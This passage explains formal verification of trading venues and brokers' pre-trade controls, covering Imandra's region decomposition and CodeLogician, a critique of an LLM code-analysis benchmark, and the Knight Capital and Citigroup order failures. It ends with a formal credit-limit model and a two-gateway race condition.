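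Many useful questions about a venue have no yes-or-no answer. For these, Imandra uses region decomposition, which divides the possible inputs into regions within which the model behaves the same way. Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that sets a customer's discount.

| Customer | Order amount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 or less | 0 |
| Standard | More than 100 | 10 |
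| Premium | 100 or less | 10 |
| Premium | More than 100 | 20 |

The infinitely many possible orders fall into only four regions. For each region, Imandra gives the conditions, the result and at least one sample input. A model of a venue can have far too many regions for anyone to read, so the user can add a side condition that limits the analysis to cases of interest, such as orders that arrive during an auction. The user can also have Imandra treat a function as a single unit and ignore the branches inside it.

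The sample inputs become tests for the production system. For standard customers, Lin and colleagues give two tests, with order amounts of 0 and 101. These cover both regions, but a system that gave the discount on every order above 50 would still pass them. A test at 100 would expose the mistake. An operator should ask for samples on both sides of each boundary, as well as one from every region.

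According to Brennan, the company runs the generated tests on the exchange's system in its test environment, investigates any discrepancy with the exchange, and repeats the process daily. The model can also be used to audit production data. Imandra advertises a "System Auditor" that checks every outcome on the venue against the formal model.

Such an audit could catch faults that would otherwise last for months. Basar describes how Hong Kong's securities regulator fined BNP Paribas HK$15 million ($1.9 million) in August 2015. The regulator alleged that the bank's dark pool had failed to execute orders by price priority for almost a year and a half, contrary to what the bank told clients.

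### A timed order that misses its auction

CodeLogician, described in the 2026 paper, adds a language model to this process. The language model translates ordinary Python code into IML, and Imandra's current reasoning engine, ImandraX, analyses the translation. If the code calls an outside library, the IML model can represent the call as an opaque function, which has a type but no definition. Any proof must then hold whatever the library does, unless the user adds assumptions about it. Proofs apply to the translation and not the Python program, so they may not hold for the program if the translation, or any other part of the model, is wrong.

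Lin and colleagues demonstrate CodeLogician on a London Stock Exchange rule about orders that expire during an auction. The exchange's auctions have a call phase, when orders arrive, and an uncrossing, when they trade. If a trader sets an order to expire during the call phase, it stays active under the exchange's trading guide until the uncrossing has finished, so that it can take part.

The Python program implements this rule by moving the expiry to one clock tick after the scheduled uncrossing. If the uncrossing is due at 2700, an order due to expire at 2700 expires at 2701 instead. The program also delays the uncrossing by an extension period if market orders remain. ImandraX's counterexample starts at 2699 with such a timed order, a remaining market order and an extension of one tick.

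| Time | Expiry check | Auction check |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | Keeps the order, because its expiry is now 2701 | Delays the uncrossing to 2701, because a market order remains |
| 2701 | Removes the order | Completes the uncrossing without the order |

Each feature works correctly on its own, but the program checks for expired orders first at every tick, so it removes the order just before the auction the order was supposed to join.

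The property Lin and colleagues checked, that an order never expires in the same tick as an uncrossing, does not quite capture the exchange's rule. The program measures time in nanoseconds, so a one-tick extension would be far too short for a real auction. With an extension of 1,000 ticks, the uncrossing moves to 3700 but the order still expires at 2701. The order again misses the auction, but this run satisfies the property because the two events happen at different times.

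ImandraX could still refute the property with a different order that is due to expire at exactly 3700. But fixing only such coincidences would leave the larger fault in place. A better property is that no order expires during a call phase. The program would satisfy it by skipping the expiry check until the uncrossing was over.

Imandra had extended the London Stock Exchange's specification, and the code it analysed was not the exchange's, so the counterexample is not evidence of a fault at the exchange.

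### Fees and net payments

A second case study covers the exchange's price list. Lin and colleagues report a proof that an immediate-or-cancel order always costs one penny more than an otherwise identical day order. Region decomposition splits the execution fee into six regions, three for displayed orders and three for hidden orders. In each group, one region covers positive rates that produce a fee below the minimum charge, another covers positive rates that produce a fee at or above it, and the third covers negative rates (rebates), to which the minimum does not apply.

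The boundaries between regions are useful to traders. At the standard rate of 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with a minimum charge of 11 pence, the minimum applies to trades below £0.11 / 0.000045 = £2,444.44. Lin and colleagues' explanation, which no proof covers, mistakenly gives the effective rate for a £1,000 trade as 11 basis points, 24 times the stated rate. A charge of 11 pence on £1,000 is 1.1 basis points, or about 2.4 times the stated rate.

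The third case study has a more serious problem. It analyses a netting engine, a program that offsets payments between a clearing house's members and calculates what each member owes or is due. ImandraX found a counterexample to the property that netting does not increase exposure. The counterexample has a payment of minus 10,834, which the program should have rejected. Lin and colleagues calculate a net exposure of 21,668, against a gross exposure of 10,834.

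An ordinary payment produces the same doubling. If A pays B £100, A's net position is −£100 and B's is +£100. The published code adds their absolute values to get a net exposure of £200 and compares this with a gross exposure of £100, so the property in the code fails for a single valid payment. Lin and colleagues report that they proved it after correcting the program, but they must have proved a different statement. They may have proved the version in their text, which says that no individual party's exposure increases. That version is true if all payments are positive.

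The other property is that all net positions add up to zero. This fails because binary floating-point numbers cannot represent most decimal amounts exactly. If A pays B £0.10 and C £0.20, the three positions add up to about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ pounds, and a program that tests for exactly zero will report an error. Lin and colleagues fixed the problem by switching to decimal arithmetic.

### A benchmark with its own answers as the standard

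Lin and colleagues also tested how well language models analyse programs without formal tools. They wrote 50 Python programs based on real systems, including an options market maker and a nuclear reactor's safety system, and three questions about each program. Five language models answered from the code alone. Four others graded the answers from 0 to 1 on seven measures, such as whether an answer gave exact thresholds and whether it reached the right conclusion.

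The average scores ranged from about 0.53 to 0.601, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. Lin and colleagues compare these with a perfect 1.0 for language models that use CodeLogician, and describe the difference of 40 to 47 percentage points as the value of formal methods. But they used CodeLogician's own answers as the ground truth, so it would score 1.0 even if those answers were wrong. If it mistranslated a program, a language model that interpreted the code correctly would lose marks.

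The lowest average score, 0.186, was for estimating the number of distinct scenarios. An estimate that differs from CodeLogician's region count by *d* scores 1 / (1 + log₂(*d* + 1)). One question was how many routing scenarios a freight program had for sea transport under geopolitical tension. CodeLogician counted 117 regions, while the language models' estimates ranged from 3 to 60. An estimate of 116 would have scored 0.5, while 60 scores 0.15 and 3 scores 0.13, so the measure barely distinguishes a rough estimate from a very poor one.

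The number of regions also depends on how the user sets up the decomposition. The question was ambiguous, so it was reasonable for several models to estimate about 15 scenarios, roughly the three levels of tension multiplied by five kinds of weather.

Questions with a definite answer are more informative. The freight program activates emergency routing when at least three of four conditions hold: the cargo is worth more than $100,000, it is needed in under 24 hours, the route costs less than $1,000, and the journey takes less than 72 hours. The program gives only numbers, so the currency is an assumption. One question was whether the first two conditions guarantee emergency routing for an approved air shipment. They do, because an air journey in this program takes at most 8 × 3 = 24 hours, so the fourth condition always holds too. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, Claude Opus 4.5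 corrected an initial mistake, and Grok Code Fast 1 got it wrong.

All five models correctly answered another question, about when the program could reject air transport for ordinary cargo. The conditions for that rejection were explicit in the code. The benchmark therefore gives some evidence that language models of that generation missed numerical interactions that a prover would catch. Measuring how much CodeLogician improves their answers would require a standard independent of CodeLogician, such as programs with bugs that people had already confirmed.

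### Who uses the models

In February 2024, Imandra (2024) announced that its product for trading venues "supervises exchange technology responsible for approximately 25% of all European equities trading." The press release named no exchange and quoted only an Imandra executive. Best Execution attributed the figure to Imandra, which repeated it in a flyer. None of the three sources includes confirmation from an exchange or regulator.

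Even if the figure is accurate, it may imply more verification than Imandra has done, because it measures how much trading takes place on the technology rather than how much of the technology Imandra has modelled. An exchange that handled 20% of European trading could contribute 20 percentage points even if Imandra had modelled only its opening auction. The press release refers to "the areas of operations that Imandra has verified," which suggests that some areas are not verified. The number of customers may also be small, since several exchanges can run on one supplier's software.

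It is also unclear whether "supervises" refers to the daily tests that Brennan describes, to audits of real trades, or to both. A discrepancy in a test environment may reveal a fault before it affects anyone, while an audit can reveal that customers have already received the wrong trades. It is also unclear who decides whether a discrepancy is a fault, and whether anyone reports it to the regulator.

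In a trade magazine article, Ignatovich and Passmore wrote that they were modelling a European dark pool for an unnamed client, a "tier one investment bank," proving fairness properties and generating tests. According to the abstract of a 2019 keynote at ICFP, an academic conference on functional programming, Goldman Sachs had by then said publicly that it used Imandra to design and audit some of its most complex trading algorithms.

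OCaml's *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning* dates the Goldman Sachs partnership to 2017 and describes proofs about the auction book of SIGMA X MTF, Goldman's European trading venue. According to the page, the verified models now check trades in production, and Citi is also a user. The page uses Imandra's success to promote the OCaml language and includes no comment from either bank.

*Using formal verification to develop higher assurance, more maintainable financial software* (Kerber, Rowat and Vosloo, 2019) lists Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Bridgewater among recent users of formal verification. This gives some support to the Goldman claim from outside Imandra, although Kerber and Rowat run their own verification company. The abstract does not link either firm to a particular tool, so it is not evidence that Bridgewater uses Imandra.

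Two companies have themselves confirmed commercial use. Itiviti, which supplied trading technology, offered its clients a joint product with Imandra for connecting to trading systems and certifying the connection. Itiviti's head of product strategy reports faster certification and better test coverage in QA Financial's *Itiviti partners with Imandra to speed FIX onboarding*. The product tests the exchange of FIX messages between firms, which can work correctly even if the venue ranks orders unfairly.

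The second is BLOX Markets, which is developing a US stock trading venue called Openpool. Imandra (2026) announced in June that BLOX would use a formal model of its message protocol to connect and certify members, and CodeLogician to verify its software. BLOX's chief executive, Khody Azmoon, endorsed the plan in the announcement, mainly for onboarding members. Openpool was not yet operating and still needed regulatory approval, so there was no trading record to compare with the model.

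OneChronos, a US ATS, would be an unusual venue to verify because it does not match orders by simple price-time priority. According to Global Trading's *OneChronos ATS 'Smart Market' Auction Puts Traders in Control*, it runs an auction every 100 milliseconds and looks for the set of winning orders with the largest total price improvement. Its Form ATS-N (OneChronos) refers to an "Expressive Bidding Service." Gurobi's *OneChronos using optimization and combinatorial auctions to innovate modern trading* reports that the auctions use Gurobi's mathematical optimiser.

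OneChronos's optimiser searches for the best set of trades in one auction, whereas a proof about the auction rules would cover every possible auction. It is unclear whether OneChronos also uses formal verification, but it could do so without verifying the whole optimiser. A small verified program could check each result for trades outside a customer's limits before the venue executed any trades, although showing that no better set of trades exists would be harder.

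### A proposal to file rules as programs

Imandra's founders wanted regulators to use formal models too. In the autumn of 2015, the trading venue IEX was applying to the SEC to become a national securities exchange. Commenters asked about its order types and whether its router had access to exchange data. Aesthetic Integration's *Investors' Exchange LLC Form 1 Application* (2015), a letter sent to the SEC on November 18 after the comment deadline, argued that English prose was the wrong format for answering such questions.

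Ignatovich and Passmore emphasised that their three-part proposal would change how venues disclose their rules, but not necessarily what they disclose.

1. The operator writes its specification, including order types, delays and the conditions that start an auction, in a language with exact mathematical meaning.
2. The operator runs this specification on its trading data every day and reports any deviation to the SEC.
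3. The SEC uses formal verification tools to look for unlawful behaviour in the design.

The second part would have made a filing much more useful for enforcement because, as noted in the letter, the SEC could not run a prose filing and compare the results with actual trades.

The letter also criticised regulators for requiring "sufficient testing" without defining it, unlike aviation regulators, who set precise test requirements. With region decomposition, one possible measure is the share of regions that the tests cover. But as the discount example shows, a program can pass a test in every region and still be wrong near a boundary.

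A white paper attached to the letter cites as a precedent Microsoft's requirement that device drivers pass its formal verification tools before it certifies the hardware for Windows. A regulator's job would be harder, because Microsoft can check all drivers against common rules, whereas each venue has its own priority rules and order types. SEC staff would need to understand each model before deciding which properties it should satisfy.

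Ignatovich and Passmore wrote that they had encoded UBS's form in less than a week and could then analyse it for key requirements "with the push of a button." That overstates their published results, which included no completed proofs. They estimated that someone who knew IEX's design could encode it within a month.

When the SEC adopted Form ATS-N in 2018, it still asked dark pools to explain their rules in prose. In November 2024, Passmore still listed formal descriptions of matching logic for regulators and market participants as a "pressing need."

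### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to formal methods is their cost. In Jane Street's *Formal methods and the future of programming*, published in June 2026, Yaron Minsky writes that for 25 years he told people the trading firm was not interested in formal methods because they were not worth the cost outside special cases such as hardware design. His example is seL4, an operating system kernel. Its developers spent 25 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code and wrote about 23 lines of proof for each line.

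The comparison with seL4 is somewhat unfair to the filing proposal, because the seL4 team verified the code that runs, whereas a venue would only have to file a model of its rules. But filing a model would not have caught most of the faults at UBS or Direct Edge unless someone also compared it with the running system. The operator would have to collect complete data, run the comparison daily and investigate every mismatch. The letter's estimate of a month covers only writing the model, not this additional work.

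Minsky has since changed his mind about how much effort proofs take. He argues that AI coding agents make proofs easier to write and also more valuable, because agents produce more code than people can review carefully. Jane Street is now building a formal methods team. Minsky acknowledges that agents cannot construct every difficult proof on their own. His argument is about software development in general, so it does not show that venues would save money by filing formal rules.

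A second objection is that few lawyers, compliance officers or SEC staff can read a formal specification. An executable model partly solves this, because a reader can enter orders and see what happens without reading the code. Brennan says the models can also generate precise English documentation. If the SEC accepted both the model and the documentation, it would need to decide which was binding when they disagreed. Language models can help with translation, but people must still decide what a rule should require. The netting example shows that even specialists can publish a property that differs from the one they describe.

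Secrecy is a harder problem. OneChronos told Global Trading that most of its core intellectual property was in the part of its design that makes expressive bidding practical. Operators of other dark pools may fear that a complete model would let competitors copy them or help traders exploit their rules. Separating the question of how to disclose rules from what to disclose offers limited reassurance, because a prose description can leave some cases unspecified, while an executable model has to produce a result for every input.

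A venue could give the full model only to the regulator, as venues did with Form ATS before 2019. This would allow audits but would not help subscribers understand the venue. The venue could instead publish a model with some parts left opaque. For OneChronos, the optimiser could be an opaque function with a published guarantee that every trade respects both sides' limits. Subscribers could rely on the guarantee without learning how the optimiser works, and the regulator could check the guarantee against the trades.

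Operators also change their systems often, and an outdated model would produce false alarms or miss new behaviour. Lin and colleagues describe a server that monitors a code base and retranslates only the parts affected by a change, which keeps a model of the code up to date. Updating the model of the filed rules from the code in the same way would be risky, because the daily comparison would then miss any change that went live before its rule took effect, as NYSE Arca's midpoint change did.

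Commercial incentives may explain much of the adoption pattern. Ignatovich and Passmore suggested in their magazine article that exchanges could sell precise specifications to members, who would connect faster and send more orders. Markets Media's *Imandra explains black box financial algos* describes another product for venues, which shows clients how the venue treats their orders and recommends ways to trade on it. The 2024 press release uses the fear of outages as a selling point, citing a report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, that traced the vast majority of market outages to software. A formal specification filed with a regulator brings the operator no comparable revenue and makes the operator's violations easier to find.

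## Pre-trade controls that failed at Knight Capital and Citigroup

A trading venue can follow all its rules and still execute millions of unintended orders. Brokers are mainly responsible for stopping such orders. In 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after its order router malfunctioned for 45 minutes. In 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares instead entered a basket worth $444 billion. Both firms had pre-trade checks, many of which worked as designed.

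### What the market access rule requires

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any check by the broker, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted Rule 15c3-5, illustrates the danger with a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

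The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires two kinds of financial check.

- **Credit and capital thresholds.** The broker must reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a limit set in advance. These limits apply in the aggregate, not just order by order.
- **Erroneous orders.** The broker must reject orders outside appropriate price or size limits, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

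The broker must also check legal requirements that apply before an order is entered, such as the marking of short sales.

All these checks must run before the order reaches the venue, and the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over them. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the checks would be policing itself. A broker may buy software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The broker may delegate some of the legal checks, but not the financial ones, to a customer that is also a registered broker. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

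The rule contains no figures. Controls must be "reasonably designed," and each broker decides what threshold is appropriate for its business.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages. These firms must also test their systems before deployment and have a kill function that cancels all unexecuted orders at once. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both require such firms to set appropriate limits and prevent erroneous orders.

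### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to venues. In the summer of 2012, Knight updated SMARS to handle a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders due to start on August 1. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to events over nine years.

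1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a running count of the shares traded for each parent order, which told it to stop when the order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the program. It did not retest Power Peg, which no longer stopped.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote the new retail code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.
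4. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the same flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Suppose a customer wants 500 shares and Power Peg buys them in lots of 100. It should stop after five trades, but without a working count of the shares bought, it continues after every trade as if it still had to buy all 500.

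In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small retail orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight could have discovered the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

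Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Where Knight's checks were

The faulty check was the share count, which should have ensured that the child orders never traded more shares than the parent order asked for. If Knight had tried to prove this property of SMARS after the 2005 change, it would have found a counterexample with just one order that had the flag set, provided the model included Power Peg. But Knight had not used Power Peg for two years, so a modeller might have left it out as dead code or assumed that no order would carry the flag. That assumption would have been reasonable until Knight reused the flag.

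A proof about Knight's new code in July 2012 would have been less useful, because it could have succeeded even though one of the eight servers would have run a different program. Comparing the files on all eight servers would have revealed this conformance failure. The SEC also thought that a written procedure requiring a double-check could have prevented the incident.

Other checks worked but were in the wrong place. Knight's customer interface, order management system and internal execution system all screened orders for errors before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so these checks were right to accept them. SMARS generated the excess orders after these checks, so proving the checks correct would not have prevented any of the bad trades. A check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have been much more valuable, but Knight did not have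 one.

Knight had a price control that covered child orders. It stopped limit prices from going more than 9.5% above the best offer for purchases, or below the best bid for sales, measured when the parent order arrived. But it exempted orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even without the exemption, a price limit would have allowed any number of trades at ordinary prices.

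The position limit was not connected to any automatic control on order entry, so SMARS went on trading after the limit was exceeded. The limit was $2 million and applied to the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. The unwanted trades accumulated there. Knight's final positions had a gross value of about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

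Knight relied on a monitoring tool called PMON, which displayed positions after trades had happened. It did not display limits or send alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening but could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account held trades from several sources.

The useful property to prove is that no order may leave the firm if it would take the firm over its capital threshold. An attempt to prove this about a model of Knight's complete order path would have failed at once. A proof about only the code that compared positions with limits would not have helped, because that code was not on the path to the market.

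In a compliance review before the market access rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A verification project that starts with a list of the firm's checks and proves each one correct would repeat this mistake.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a disaster recovery test to generate live quotes. The mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

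### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the spreadsheet tool that could break an index down into its component shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

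PTE accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so PTE created orders in 349 stocks with a total value of $444 billion. (Multiplying the two numbers gives nearly $446 billion, but both regulators use the lower figure.)

The trader then looked at a field that normally displayed the basket's value. PTE calculated this value by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price, which came from an external data feed. The feed was down, so the price defaulted to −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which, except for the minus sign, was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

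Citigroup's systems stopped most of the basket, in stages.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PTE cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system CitiSmart did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart began to trade them, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| CitiSmart never suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The orders began trading at 8:56. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads orders over the day in line with usual trading volume, so only a small part of each order reached the exchanges at first. This pacing greatly limited the damage, although it was not designed as a risk control. By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. A major index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup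 lost $48 million.

Two teams were supposed to watch for such problems. One was on leave and had handed its work to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about large orders and was calling other trading desks to find out why the market had fallen. The other team used software that filtered out most of the alerts, and it sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the error by looking at a separate risk system.

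The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The PRA, which supervises the financial soundness of large firms, fined it £33,880,000 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). Both amounts include a 30% discount for settling early.

### Which of Citigroup's checks failed

PTE had hard blocks, which cancelled an order outright, and soft blocks, which produced a warning that the trader could override.

| What PTE checked | Threshold | Type |
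|---|---|---|
| Value of each order | $2 billion | Hard |
| Shares in each order | 200 million | Hard |
| Value of each order | $50 million | Soft |
| Each order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | 30% | Soft |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft |

The basket triggered 711 warnings. PTE displayed them in one pop-up window, with 18 lines visible at a time and the hard and soft blocks mixed together. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling through the list. A final window showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK."

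The most important fault was that PTE had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's corresponding desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion, and the FCA concluded that such a block in London would have cancelled every order. Comparing the London and New York configurations would have revealed the omission without a theorem prover, while proofs about each existing check in London would not have.

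Two of Citigroup's limits were too high. The hard block of $2 billion per order let through 291 orders averaging about $670 million, more than ten times the value of the whole intended basket. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million. A control in CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

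A proof that PTE rejects every order above its limit cannot show that the limit is sensible if the proof holds for any limit, $2 billion as well as $250 million. But a firm can use a model to see which plausible mistakes a proposed limit would catch. On May 13, 2022, Citigroup set a $4 billion hard block on the London desk's baskets. Typing a dollar value into the units field multiplies the trade by 7,684 at that day's index price, so the new block would stop this mistake for any intended trade above about $520,000. It would not stop a trader who added a zero to a $58 million basket. Stopping the resulting $580 million order would depend on the soft warnings again, or on the limits for individual stocks.

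Orders also bypassed PTE's hard block on any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, because the block applied only to orders that did not use CitiSmart's algorithms. The block would have stopped the whole basket if it had covered the algorithms too. Formal verification could find this gap if the property covered every route out of PTE. If the modeller copied the design and stated a separate property for each route, verification would miss the gap because all of the properties would hold.

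The missing price exposed a fault in the checking code. The basket triggered the $100 million soft block, but the warning displayed "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" instead of the basket's total value (its wave notional). The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this message. A safer system would not send a basket it could not value. If someone had stated that requirement as a property, a missing price would have been an obvious counterexample.

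Whether a prover would find the flaw would depend on the model's assumptions. A modeller may require prices to be positive to rule out absurd counterexamples, as Imandra's did for the UBS pool, but a price of −1 did occur in PTE. A modeller who excludes such inputs needs to confirm that the running system excludes them too.

Soft blocks limit what a proof can establish because the outcome depends on a person. Even if PTE were proven to always display the warning, the trader could still click through it. Citigroup had known about this weakness. According to the PRA, an internal audit in August 2020 reported that nobody monitored whether overrides in PTE were appropriate. Three months later, another trader dismissed a PTE warning that reflected a real software fault, and explained that such pop-ups were frequent.

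Traders could also weaken a limit by changing it. From January 2020 to February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade value in a Citigroup system that quoted prices for derivatives, including 31 increases. The traders needed approval from a risk committee but did not know it. A proof that treats the limit as fixed would not cover such changes. The model would have to include the procedure for changing the limit and who may use it.

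### Two earlier failures at Citigroup

The PRA also describes an incident better suited to formal verification. In January 2021, Citigroup's staff decided to switch off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. A bug in the change also switched off the router's duplicate-order, volume and price checks.

Nobody noticed until May, when the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The exchange detected the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped the orders by 14:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate. Citigroup's risk staff had received no alerts because the alerts came from the check that was switched off.

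Here, the checking code changed in a way its owners did not intend. The property to prove is that the new router still rejects every order the old one rejected, except those that only the deliberately removed checks caught. Garg and Sarswat similarly compared an old program with a new one for their matching engine. A duplicate order would be a counterexample, and sending one to the router after the change would also have revealed the error.

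The reason for the change, that the router's checks were redundant, may also have been wrong for some orders, which went straight to the router without passing through CitiSmart's algorithms. According to the PRA, Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow orders across them. Such testing makes this kind of mistake hard to find.

In the other incident, in May 2018, a correct check contributed to a loss. A client was moving 3,516,027 shares of a company from another bank to Citigroup, which required Citigroup to enter matching orders to buy and sell them at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, in time for the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The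 purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit satisfied its property, since it let no oversized order through, but Citigroup needed a guarantee that either both orders in the pair would trade or neither would. The 2022 basket raises the same issue. The 58 orders that were too large to be genuine were good reason for PTE to stop the other 291, but its hard blocks treated each order separately.

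### A recent penalty for similar faults

Brokers are still penalised for weaknesses like these. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 fine and a censure under Rule 15c3-5. In several circumstances, the firm had sent orders to the exchange without adequate checks for errors. Until July 2025, it also lacked an adequate system for documenting and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, the weakness that Citigroup's auditors had reported five years earlier.

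Both faults can occur even when the code that compares an order with its limit is correct, because an order can reach the exchange without the right check, or a trader can override a correct warning. One settlement does not show how common such faults are, and the small fine may mean that they did little harm.

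## A credit limit check written as a formal specification

This illustrative model of a credit check is much simpler than any broker's system, but it allows a complete proof. Small, realistic changes to the model break that proof.

### A limit that holds after every event

The model keeps three amounts of money for one client. *F* is the value of the client's trades so far today, *O* is the value of the client's open orders, and *L* is the limit. The property is that the client's total, *F* + *O*, is at most *L* in every state the system can reach. Open orders count because any of them may trade at any moment without a further check.

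All orders are limit orders to buy. An order's value is its limit price times the number of shares it has yet to buy. Four kinds of event can change the state.

| Event | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New order of value *v* | *F* + *O* + *v* ≤ *L*, otherwise reject | *O* rises by *v* |
| Fill of an amount *x* of an open order | *x* is no more than the order's open value | *O* falls by *x* and *F* rises by at most *x* |
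| Cancel an order with *r* still open | None | *O* falls by *r* |
| Replace an order with *r* open by one with *s* open | *F* + *O* − *r* + *s* ≤ *L*, otherwise reject | *O* changes by *s* − *r* |

The proof is by induction. At the start of the day *F* and *O* are zero, so the property holds. Suppose it holds before some event. If the event is a new order or a replacement, the condition in the table requires the new total to be within the credit limit. A fill moves value from *O* to *F*, so the total stays the same, or falls if the buyer gets a better price than the order's limit price. A cancellation can only lower the total, and a rejected request changes nothing. The property therefore holds after any number of events in any sequence.

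A check that rejected every order would satisfy this property. A useful check must also accept every order that fits within the limit, and the model has both properties.

The proof treats *L* as fixed. If *F* + *O* is $9 million and a risk manager cuts the limit from $10 million to $8 million, the property fails at once, even though the check worked correctly. Cancelling $1 million of open orders would restore it, unless the client has already traded the full $9 million. A firm that changes limits during the day needs a weaker property, for example that no new order or replacement takes the total above the limit in force at the time.

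### Two gateways and one remaining million

In the model, checking an order and adding it to *O* are a single step. A real broker may run several gateways, which are programs on separate machines that check orders and send them on. Each gateway reads the client's total, compares it with the limit and then updates the total.

Suppose the limit is $10 million, and the client has traded $6 million and has another $3 million in open orders. The client sends a $1 million order through each of two gateways at almost the same moment.

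| Step | Gateway A | Gateway B | *F* + *O* ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 9 and finds room for 1 | | 9 |
| 2 | | Reads 9 and finds room for 1 | 9 |
| 3 | Accepts its order and adds 1 | | 10 |
| 4 | | Accepts its order and adds 1 | 11 |

Both gateways do the comparison correctly, but the figure that Gateway B read is out of date by step 4. The induction also fails at step 4, because proving that step safe requires showing that the room under the limit found at step 2 is still there, and step 3 has used it. A fill or a cancellation between steps 2 and 4 would have done no harm, because neither raises the total.

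A model checker, software that explores every reachable state of a model, would find this counterexample almost immediately. Two gateways with two steps each allow six sequences, and the limit fails in the four where both gateways read before either writes. A tester who sends one order at a time will see only the other two. In production, the interval between reading and writing may last microseconds, so the fault could go unnoticed until a burst of orders arrives.

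The excess can also be much larger than one order. If each gateway counts its own orders but receives only occasional updates on the others', each can use up all the remaining room. With $1 million of room left, four gateways could take the total to $13 million. At the start of the day, when the whole limit is free, they could take it to $40 million.

The same weakness can arise within one firm's software. Software AG's *About the ClientCreditLimitRiskFirewallRule* describes a credit check that relies on a separate position tracker to count the client's orders. The customer's programmers must send the tracker every order event after the check approves the order. If they don't, the check may approve orders that breach the limit. Software AG advises keeping the check and the tracker in the same context, a part of the program that handles events one at a time.

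### Three ways to repair the race

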